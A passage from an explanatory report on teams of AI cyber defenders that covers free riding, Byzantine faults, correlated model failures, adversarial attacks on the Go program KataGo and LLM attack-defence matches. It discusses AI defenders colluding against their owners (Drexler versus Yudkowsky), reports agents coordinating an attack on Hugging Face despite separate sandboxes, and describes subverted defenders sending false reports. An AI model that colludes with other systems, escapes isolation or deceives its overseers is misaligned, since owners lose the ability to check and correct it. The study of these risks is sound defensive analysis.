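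The commander avoided duplication but rarely sent anyone to look for intruders. Only 16 of the 39,077 tasks it assigned were scouting, and intruders were out of every defender's sight 59% of the time, compared with 41% for the consensus team. These teams all ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model. With a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the commander team suffered a breach in 8 of 60 games with perfect communication, down from 15, so the experiment doesn't show that central command is always worse.

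The auction's fixed rules seem to have protected the team from its own models. In the main comparison, each model could choose bid adjustments only from a short list. When Ullah and colleagues let the cheap model set the weights in the bidding formula itself, the consensus team's breach rate rose from 15% to 53%. The game also paused for about two seconds while a model made each decision, whereas a real intruder would keep acting during that time.

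### Who pays for the common defence?

A hospital that detects an attack has already stopped it, so its warning helps only the others. Sending a warning takes staff time and may be embarrassing, so each hospital has a reason to receive warnings without sending any, which economists call free riding. In the earlier example, if hospitals send warnings about only half of the attacks they detect, about 35 hospitals are successfully attacked instead of 19.

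How bad free riding gets depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, compared goods that depend on total effort with those that depend on the least or greatest individual effort. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same three cases to computer systems. When total effort counts, as in a search for flaws, the defender with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work and the others free ride. When the least effort counts, the defender with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of protection for everyone.

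Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about goods that depend on the weakest member, because nobody can rely on somebody else to make up for their own neglect. If the members are alike, each has a reason to match the others, but hospitals differ. Suppose ten of them share a records network, and a break-in at any one exposes all the records. Nine each have a 99% chance of getting through a year without a break-in, but the tenth is a small clinic with an 80% chance, so the network's chance is 73%. If the nine larger hospitals cut their own risk to a tenth, the network's chance rises only to 79%. If they instead pay to raise the clinic's chance to 99%, the network's chance rises to 90%.

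An owner of all ten could move the money, so free riding is mainly a problem for alliances of separate organisations, and much less for an ensemble of AI systems that belongs to one hospital. Varian also found that adding members makes a system more reliable when reliability depends on total effort, but less reliable when it depends on the weakest member. An alliance that shares warnings therefore has reason to admit everyone, while one that shares access to records should be more careful about whom it admits.

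### Lost messages and false ones

An attacker that overhears the defenders' messages learns which of its exploits no longer work. It can also try to block the messages. In Ullah and colleagues' game, a short radio range hurt the commander team most, because only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. The consensus team's radio network was in one piece only 14% of the time, yet the team suffered no more breaches than before. Its defenders could still act on their own bids when they lost contact. Most of the changes in the table could be due to chance, but the commander team's 18-point rise is probably real, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 36 points.

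A subverted defender is harder to deal with, because it can send different messages to different teammates. Suppose there are three defenders, and the first tells the second to shut the hospital's login gateway but tells the third to leave it open. When the other two compare orders, the third tells the second that the order was to leave the gateway open, and the second can't tell whether the first or the third is lying. With a fourth defender, the three that received orders can compare them and follow the majority, which is enough to outvote one liar.

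*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proves the general rule that honest members can always reach agreement only if they make up more than two thirds of the group. Tolerating one traitor therefore takes four defenders, and tolerating two takes seven. This limit applies when members can misreport the messages they pass on. If every defender uses unforgeable signatures, the second and third defenders can show each other the conflicting orders and expose the first. The honest members can then agree however many traitors there are.

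The defenders may still agree on something false. In the drone game, the subverted defender reported false locations for an intruder, and the commander accepted at least one in 55 of 60 games. No voting rule or signature can fix this unless another defender has seen the intruder for itself.

Shared warnings are also vulnerable to false reports. If 99 hospitals automatically shut down a service whenever one of them reports an attack, a single subverted defender can shut it down everywhere. The hospitals could wait for a second report before acting, but then about 37 of them would fall to a real attack instead of 19.

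### Could AI defenders collude?

Russell's objection to protector robots becomes harder to answer if AI defenders can cooperate against their owners as well as against attackers. An owner who uses one AI system to check another has to trust that they won't cover for each other.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), Eric Drexler argues that designers can prevent such collusion, because a joint deception can fail if even one participant exposes it. Designers can use many systems with different training, knowledge and roles, restrict communication between them, and reward them for finding each other's errors. A system that wanted to deceive its owner could then never be sure that the others would go along. If each of 30 systems independently had a 90% chance of going along, the chance that all 30 would do so is only about 4%.

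Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects this in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, even if they knew it only roughly. Twenty superintelligences with different goals would then cooperate with each other but not with humanity. If he is right, the 30 decisions are not independent, and 30 systems may be no safer than one.

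Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about whether designers can keep AI systems uncertain about one another. Drexler's precautions limit what each system knows and whom it can talk to. Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligence could infer what it wasn't told, in which case those limits would fail when they mattered most. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to each view. OpenAI's agents coordinated it despite their separate sandboxes, so designers can't assume that isolation will work. But about 500 of the agents stayed out of the attack, so they did not all act together. The agents were also far from the superintelligences Yudkowsky describes.

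Drexler's precautions also make cooperation harder, because a channel that lets defenders collude is often the same one that lets them cooperate. In the two-server example, forbidding shared plans would halve the number of attacks the defenders stop, while in the three-server example it would lower the share they stop by only 5 percentage points. An owner could therefore, with little loss, isolate systems that work separately, and watch more closely those that have to act together.

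### CAGE Challenge 4

Much of the experimental evidence on teams of AI defenders comes from TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, part of a series of public competitions that began in 2021. TTCP is a defence research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The organisers, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, wanted to test whether defenders that learn as a team by trial and error could protect networks too large for one defender (*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, 2025).

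*Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) describes five AI defenders protecting a simulated company network. Four guard one zone each, and the fifth guards the three headquarters zones. Simulated staff use the network, and occasionally one opens a phishing email that lets an attacker in. The defenders can inspect a machine, remove a malicious program, set up a decoy, block traffic between zones, or fully restore a machine, which takes it offline for a while. The team loses points when staff can't work or the attacker disrupts a service, so scores are negative and the best possible score is about zero.

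Each defender sees only its own part of the network, but can send the others one byte (eight yes-or-no signals) at each of the game's 500 steps. The rules don't define the byte's meaning. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used five of the signals to indicate which defenders' zones an attack seemed to come from, two for how badly the sender's zone was compromised, and one for whether the sender was busy.

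Using these messages, a team trained by trial and error averaged a score of −493 against several attackers, while a team of language models averaged −2,547. The language models sometimes misread who had sent a message. They also avoided restoring machines, possibly because their instructions stressed the disruption this causes. Castro and colleagues played only two games per setting, and their language-model team ran on GPT-4o-mini, a now very old model. They also didn't test the trained team without messages, so the scores don't show how much the messages helped.

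Defenders can do well without sending each other messages. Researchers usually compare new defenders with two systems, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and KEEP's original competition entry sent no messages. Rice, Park and Kwasinski reran both systems in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) and got −191 for KEEP and −131 for H-MARL Expert, close to the published scores. The defenders in a team share one score, so training can teach them to coordinate even if they never communicate.

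Rice and colleagues also found that knowing whether a teammate is busy can matter a lot. The simulator drops, without notice, any order to a defender that is still carrying out its last one. They added a supervisor that had the intruders' locations and ordered defenders to restore the affected machines. When it sent orders without checking whether defenders were busy, only 61% of its orders to KEEP's defenders took effect, and 36% of those to H-MARL's. Waiting until each defender was free improved the average score by 173 points for KEEP and 316 for H-MARL against an attacker that focused on doing damage. Part of this gain came from the test's design, because the supervisor sent no orders for 32 steps after each one, even if that order had no effect.

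The published scores are a weak guide to which team defends better. The simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, and these deductions account for about four fifths of the gap between KEEP and H-MARL. Chance also affects the scores, since KEEP's ranged from −317 to −190 when Rice and colleagues retrained it from three random starting points. Both systems lost about six times as many points against the attacker that concentrated on damage as against the standard one. An adaptive adversary would learn from the defence, but neither of these attackers does.

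### Planners, executors and simple rules

Newer language models do much better than Castro and colleagues' team, though in different tests. In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) divided the work between a planner, which chooses the part of the network to protect, and an executor, which can isolate a machine there, set up a decoy or do nothing. On simulated networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines, they compared language models with a planner and executor that they had trained separately for each network.

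When Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, both planned the defence and carried it out, the attacker moved from one machine to another in only about 1% of steps and did almost no damage, whatever the size of the network. The model needed no retraining. Using a language model only as the planner helped little, so the main difficulty was carrying out the plan. Smaller models performed less well on larger networks, and extra training in cybersecurity did not reliably make up the difference. These results are some evidence against LeCun's premise that specialised machines always win, but the attacker followed a fixed sequence of steps.

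*BlueSTAR* (2026) tests a different division of labour on working practice networks that include office computers and industrial equipment. Fixed rules deal quickly with unmistakable threats, while a language model connects weaker signs from different machines over time. Together they contained attacks that the rules alone could not, and did no worse on attacks that the rules could already handle. The raw security logs were too long and noisy for the language model to use, so other software first extracted the suspicious events and grouped them by who seemed responsible.

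## Do many AI defenders fail independently of one another?

A second defender adds protection only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. BlueSTAR's language model caught attacks that its fixed rules missed, probably because the two work so differently. Ten copies of one language model might all miss the same attack.

### One flaw behind ten layers

Lohn's ten layers each fail 43% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together on about 0.02% of attempts. But suppose all ten run on the same AI model, and 1% of attempts contain something that makes that model fail. Then all ten fail together on about 1.02% of attempts. Using twenty layers reduces this to about 1.00%, and adding more can't reduce it below 1%.

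This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several defences at once. With it, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through rises from 0.1% to 5%. An attacker who sees which attempt worked can also repeat it, and may then succeed every time. A hospital with these ten layers would gain more by halving the 1% than by adding any number of layers.

### Twenty-seven programs

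The classic test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tried this with 27 students at two American universities, who each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

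Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and other students allowed for only one of these. The shared mistakes came from both universities, so keeping the programmers apart had not made their errors independent. One explanation Knight and Leveson offered is that some parts of a problem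 are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

Knight and Leveson tested only one small program, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems writing the programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of these failed on the same input for 429 of a million random inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle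 that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But nearly all the remaining failures were shared. About 32% of the groups failed on at least one input, and those groups failed on 416 inputs on average. If three programs each failed independently on 416 inputs in a million, their majority would be wrong on only about one input in two million.

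The averages also overstate how well voting works as a defence, because they describe random inputs, while an attacker looks for an input that works. About 44% of the single programs failed on at least one of the million inputs, compared with 32% of the groups. If an attacker could try every one of those inputs, voting would reduce the share of beatable systems by only about a quarter, even though it cut the average number of failures by two thirds.

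*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all five programs, the share was 24%. Failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest that a program must accept, and attackers have good reason to try those inputs.

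### Specialists that share a weakness

An older experiment, reported in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017), did include an attacker who knew the defences. It tested image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by altering a picture slightly. One ensemble combined a generalist with specialists, each covering a different set of categories. The attack fooled the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once on every picture tested, though it had to alter the pictures 81% more than for a single classifier. Another combined three detectors, any one of which could flag an attack. Evading all three took 60% more alteration than fooling an undefended classifier, but the changes were still too small to see.

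Pictures built to evade one detector also evaded a second one 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair. At 96%, the second detector adds almost no protection. *ATHENA* (2020) argues for larger ensembles because two or three defences rarely cover every kind of attack, while in a large and diverse set, some defences can stop attacks that others miss.

These experiments used small pictures and classifiers that are now very old, so they are a poor guide to how well today's language models would do. But they are a counterexample to LeCun's claim that specialised machines always win, because one attack beat all the specialists even though their designers had chosen them to complement one another.

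### How often language models err together

Most ensembles of AI defenders now use language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

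Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models as judges that decide which of two answers is better. That is closer to a defender's job of deciding whether a message is an attack. They measured the error correlation ρ, which is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err together. The statistical evidence from n judges is then worth that of this many independent ones:

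n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their main group had ten judges and a ρ of 0.21, making it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The table gives their results for several groups on the same 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
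|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three competing companies, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

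The correlation between pairs of defenders doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three defenders each miss half of all attacks, and any two both miss a quarter, as if they were independent. All three might still miss the same quarter of attacks, or there might be no attack that all three miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed together. On 5.2% of the mathematics problems (17 of 330), every model was wrong, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Like the 1% in the ten-layer example, this rate is a minimum that adding more of the same models won't lower.

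An ensemble's performance also depends on how it combines its members' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Letting any one defender block an attack prevents the others from outvoting it, but causes more false alarms, as adding layers does.

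### Does the overlap grow with capability?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, and the table above is consistent with it.

Better models can fail together less often even when their errors are more correlated. If two judges each err with probability q and their errors have correlation ρ, both err with probability q² + ρq(1 − q). This is about 16% for two of the small open models and about 5% for two of the three models from competing companies. However, the second judge in the better pair removes a smaller share of the first one's errors, about 40% instead of just over half.

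Faulty tests may exaggerate the trend. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that models sometimes agreed on an answer that was marked wrong only because the test was flawed. Better models would agree on such answers more often, and each agreement would count as a shared error.

Other results go against the trend. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models' programs failed in ways less similar to other models' programs, although repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed in similar ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, over 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among the weaker models. The overlap evidently depends on the task, so a hospital can't use results from exam questions to predict how often its own defenders will miss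 the same attack.

### Where shared failures come from

The most obvious source of correlated failure is a shared base model. If a hospital's mail filter and login monitor are both adapted from one model, a message that manipulates the filter may also manipulate the monitor. On the larger leaderboard, sharing an architecture raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by about 7.

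Models sold under different brands can also have common origins. *Three Ceilings* (2026) lists shared training text, distillation (training one model on another's output) and similar methods of shaping a model's behaviour after its initial training. Buyers can't always see these links. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

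The other causes of shared failure lie outside the models. CSET warns that machine-learning defences create new dependencies on widely used data, tools and services. Ten defenders from ten companies will all stop if they run in the same data centre and it loses power. Defenders can also share a mistake in their instructions. If the hospital leaves the contractor's connection off the list of things to guard, every defender may ignore it.

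### Four remedies and what they cost

Six leading models were together equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding the five small open models doubled that to 3.8. But the small models were weaker judges, and with their votes included, the group was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second set of questions, it was more accurate than those three. Choosing a different kind of model may help more than choosing the same kind from another company. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), RoBERTa, an older model that labels text but doesn't write it, made different errors from the generative models. But running ten models costs roughly ten times as much as running one of similar size, and the hospital has to maintain them all.

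Giving defenders different information can make them less likely to fail together. One might read incoming email while another sees only network traffic, so text that manipulates the first never reaches the second. However, each defender then has less information to work with. Separate instructions can also help, though someone has to write everything twice. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which engineers wrote two specifications independently and compared them mathematically, which exposed faults before anyone had written the program.

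Defenders can also use checks that don't involve AI, such as a fixed limit on how many patient records can leave the network in an hour. The limit works the same way however persuasive the attacker's text is, but it also delays a doctor who has a good reason to exceed it. Another check is to stop whenever two systems disagree. In the 1980s, the Airbus A310 ran two separate programs for its wing flaps and disconnected the system if their results differed too much, and Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. Stopping requires a safe state to fall back on, which an infusion pump may not have, and the check misses errors that both programs make.

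A person who reviews the largest transfers may also catch errors that a second AI model would repeat, although people work more slowly than models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three companies' models when they forecast events. It cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including those an attacker would choose. Testing can't give this assurance about very rare failures. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, testers need about three billion tests without a failure, which would take 95 years at one test per second. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments also can't establish that failures are independent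 at such low rates.

However, a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions. The four student programs that compared cosines would have passed a proof that treated numbers as exact. As Buterin acknowledged, a definition of "secure" can also be incomplete. Correct behaviour is especially hard to define for a mail filter that must recognise deception.

### One platform or ten?

Diversity can also help an attacker who needs to break only one system. A hospital with three brands of login gateway has three sets of flaws, and a flaw in any one gateway may let an intruder in. Different products are therefore more useful when an attacker must get through all of them in turn than when each is a separate entrance.

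A common platform also lets one repair protect every hospital in a group. In the earlier example, 100 hospitals each have a 5% chance of detecting an attack and share warnings instantly. If they all use one platform, a single exploit breaches about 19 of them before the repair. If they use ten platforms, with ten hospitals on each, an exploit for one platform breaches only about 7.6 hospitals, but the repair does not help the other 90.

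The comparison then depends on how hard the exploits are to find. Suppose the defenders can do a fixed amount of testing. By Anderson's rule, the time an attacker needs to find a flaw grows in proportion to the testing already done, so dividing the tests among ten platforms makes a flaw in each ten times quicker to find. In the time it takes to find one exploit for the common platform, the attacker finds about ten for the separate ones. If it finds one for each, it breaches about 76 hospitals instead of 19. But if flaws are dense, as in Anderson's million-bug example, concentrating the tests on one platform hardly slows the attacker. An exploit for the common platform then takes about as long to find as one for a separate platform, and it breaches more hospitals.

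The common platform also loses its advantage if the attacker strikes before anyone can install a repair. One exploit used on all 100 hospitals at once breaches 95 of them. Ten exploits, one for each of ten platforms, also breach 95 in total. But if the attacker finds and uses them one at a time, each breaches only nine or ten hospitals, and those not yet attacked have time to prepare.

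## What happened when adaptive attackers met AI defenders in experiments?

Hospitals that have time to prepare still have to learn the right lesson from attacks on others, because an adaptive attacker may use a variation of an earlier attack. Researchers have studied this problem closely in the board game Go, where two programs can play each other thousands of times.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

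In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo stayed fixed while the attackers learned, and they could show it any position and see how it would respond, much as a criminal can buy a mail filter and test messages on it.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo, and the attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

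A second attacker, trained against the repaired version with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, found a different weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The second attacker won 97% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million steps per move, about 2,400 times as many, each move would take over an hour on a good home computer, and KataGo still lost 72% of games.

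Human amateurs can beat this attacker, because it plays Go badly and has only learned to exploit KataGo. The result supports LeCun's claim that specialised machines beat general ones, but here the attacker was the specialised machine, and training it took only a seventh of the compute used to train KataGo.

### Retraining the defender

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, for about half as long as before. The retrained attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the new version when that version used 4,096 steps per move.

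*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and new attackers beat all of them. The first was continued training on ring positions by KataGo's developers. For the second, the researchers alternated nine times between training an attacker and retraining KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's.

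| Defender | New attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
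| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the nine-round defender used 4,096 steps instead of 512. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the institute that led the work (FAR.AI), reports that the first attack in the table wins only 27% of games at 65,536 steps.

Defenders easily learned to beat an attack that didn't change. In the nine-round contest, each retrained defender soon beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time, and it usually beat the earlier ones too. But it then lost to attacks that used rings of a slightly different size or shape, which a person who knows the trick can handle easily. In Majumdar and Chavan's terms, each repair stopped the attack the defender had seen but left it vulnerable to much of the same family of attacks.

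Tseng and colleagues think their results suggest that attackers have the advantage. The gift attack took 6% as much computing as its victim's training, and the last attacker of the nine rounds took 26%. However, the victim's training includes learning to play Go in the first place. Within the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as retraining the defender. A defender that could keep retraining might therefore make each new attack require a lot of computing for what it gains. Each attack would still work until the next retraining, which is bearable in a game of Go but not where the loss is irreversible.

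Every defender in these games played alone, but the results offer some evidence about using several different ones. Without further training, the original ring attacker beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, in 6.1% and 3.5% of games, and the vision transformer in 2.5%. A Go expert among the researchers learned the attack from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have since used it against several more programs. A team of different programs would probably stop most attacks designed for just one of them. But the programs share the underlying weakness, so an attacker that could train against the whole team might still find a ring that beats them all.

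### AlphaStar's league

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the shared weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, because an opponent that plays the same way may never try the ring. Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only against its latest version may switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never learn to play all three at random.

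DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the computer game StarCraft II in 2019, avoided some of these problems by training in a league. The league had three main players, one for each of the game's species, and nine exploiters. Three exploiters played only against the main players and looked for weaknesses in them. The other six looked for weaknesses across the whole league. An exploiter didn't need to be good at StarCraft in general, as long as it found a way to beat its opponents.

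The league regularly saved copies of its members as future opponents to keep main players from forgetting how to beat old strategies. It also matched each main player more often against opponents that had been beating it. The league periodically reset exploiters to an earlier starting point, which made them search for new weaknesses instead of refining their attacks on old ones. AlphaStar eventually ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server.

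In this design, many systems strengthen one, which then plays alone. A hospital could do the same by having several AI attackers test its mail filter before criminals do. But AlphaStar's ranking doesn't show how it would fare against an attacker like the one Wang and colleagues used, because its human opponents couldn't practise against a fixed copy of it for thousands of games. Wang and colleagues suggested that a league might be more robust than self-play, though it would take more computation. The nine rounds of Go training resembled a league with one exploiter at a time, and all the exploiters used some form of the ring. More varied exploiters might have prepared KataGo better.

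Fixed safeguards on language models have often failed once attackers adapted to them. But *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that models became steadily more robust by training against an attacker that also kept learning.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a more recent contest on simulated robots. AI coding agents wrote attacks on a self-driving car and a walking humanoid, and one shared defender wrote countermeasures. Over eight generations, new attacks defeated old defences and new defences restored some of the lost protection, but some failures persisted throughout. By the fifth generation, the attackers had begun to target the new defence itself. The contest ran only once for each robot, so another run might have gone differently.

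### Attack-and-defence matches

Computer security has its own version of such games, in which each team defends its own machine while attacking its opponents'. In 2016, seven fully automatic systems competed in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each system searched the same software for flaws, repaired its own copy and attacked the others' copies. It lost points if a repair broke or slowed the software. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the contest took place on a purpose-built network with no outside connection. The contest showed that one automatic defender could keep working against six automatic attackers, though only on software written for the occasion. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge used real software, but its teams didn't attack one another.

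Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues held 23 such matches between teams of language-model agents in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a different paper from the 2026 one of the same title on guarding points along attack paths. Each team had one attacker and one defender, both running Claude Sonnet 4. Both teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes. The defender had full control of its own team's machine, while the attacker knew only the address of the other team's. A team could earn up to 300 points by capturing two flags, which are files that prove how far an intruder got, and up to 200 for keeping its own services running.

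Twelve matches were draws, and in nine of those, both teams finished with all their availability points and no flags. Availability decided ten of the 11 matches that had a winner, and flags decided the other. Teams captured flags in only two of those ten, and in both matches each team took one. The teams had orders not to knock each other's services offline, but defenders often damaged their own by changing settings unrelated to the flaw.

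| Result | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender found a vulnerability | 60.9% |
| Defender repaired at least one vulnerability | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired one and services stayed fully available | 23.9% |
| The same, and no attacker got in | 15.2% |

The defenders did significantly better than the attackers only when a repair counted even if it took services down. By that measure, 54.3% of defenders succeeded, while 28.3% of attackers got in. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. When services also had to stay up, as a hospital would require, the share of successful defenders fell to 23.9%. It fell to 15.2% when they also had to keep every attacker out. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

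This doesn't show that attack and defence are equally hard. The rates were 28.3% and 23.9%, but with only 46 teams, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The rates also measure different achievements, since a defender could repair one flaw while the attacker used another.

The match results suggest that this happened, or that some repairs came too late. Attackers got into eight of the 25 machines where the defender had repaired something (32%) and five of the 21 where it had not (24%). The difference could easily be chance, and some machines may have had flaws that were easier for both sides to find. Even so, the results show no sign that repairs kept attackers out.

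Fifteen minutes was too short for many multi-step attacks, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Balassone and colleagues also couldn't always tell whether an attack failed because of the defender or because the attacker did nothing useful. The model they used is now old, and agents have since become much better at repairing software without breaking it. In each of the 250 tasks in *CWE-bench* (2026), an agent receives a program and a description of the threats to it, but isn't told what the flaw is or where it is. A repair passes only if it blocks the exploits and the program still works. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 67% of first attempts, though there was no attacker to respond to its repairs.

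Its four-attempt score is relevant to a defender that runs several copies of one model. If each attempt at each task had an independent 67% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The actual figure was 79%, because the agent failed some tasks repeatedly. Extra copies therefore help less than they would if attempts were independent, and a defender without the benchmark's tests also has to work out which repair is correct.

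The 2025 matches provide little evidence about cooperation because each team had a single defender. The 2026 paper *Cybersecurity AI* reports later matches of the same kind in which a team's attacker and defender shared a map of possible attack paths, which software drew from the agents' own logs. On one machine, teams with shared maps won 55% of matches and lost 15% against teams whose two agents had separate maps, with the rest presumably draws. On another, they won 52.4% and lost 28.6% against teams without maps. Sharing probably helped because the two teams' machines were identical, so the defender could use whatever the attacker learned about the opponent's machine to decide what to repair. However, the percentages suggest only about 20 matches per comparison, and the likely score in the second, 11 wins to six, could well be luck.

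### Networks without defenders

Testing longer attacks requires a cyber range, a practice network on which agents can work for hours. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes two ranges. One requires a 32-step attack on a company network, and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, performance kept rising as the models used more computing power per attempt, with no sign of levelling off.

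In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May the best model completed that attack in six of ten attempts and completed the industrial attack in three of ten.

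Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and it planned to add real-time defence to later tests. The results therefore show what an attacker can do when it is free to keep trying, which corresponds to a detection chance of zero in Lohn's formulas. They provide no evidence about how well one defender, or many, would do against it.

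### Networks with live defenders

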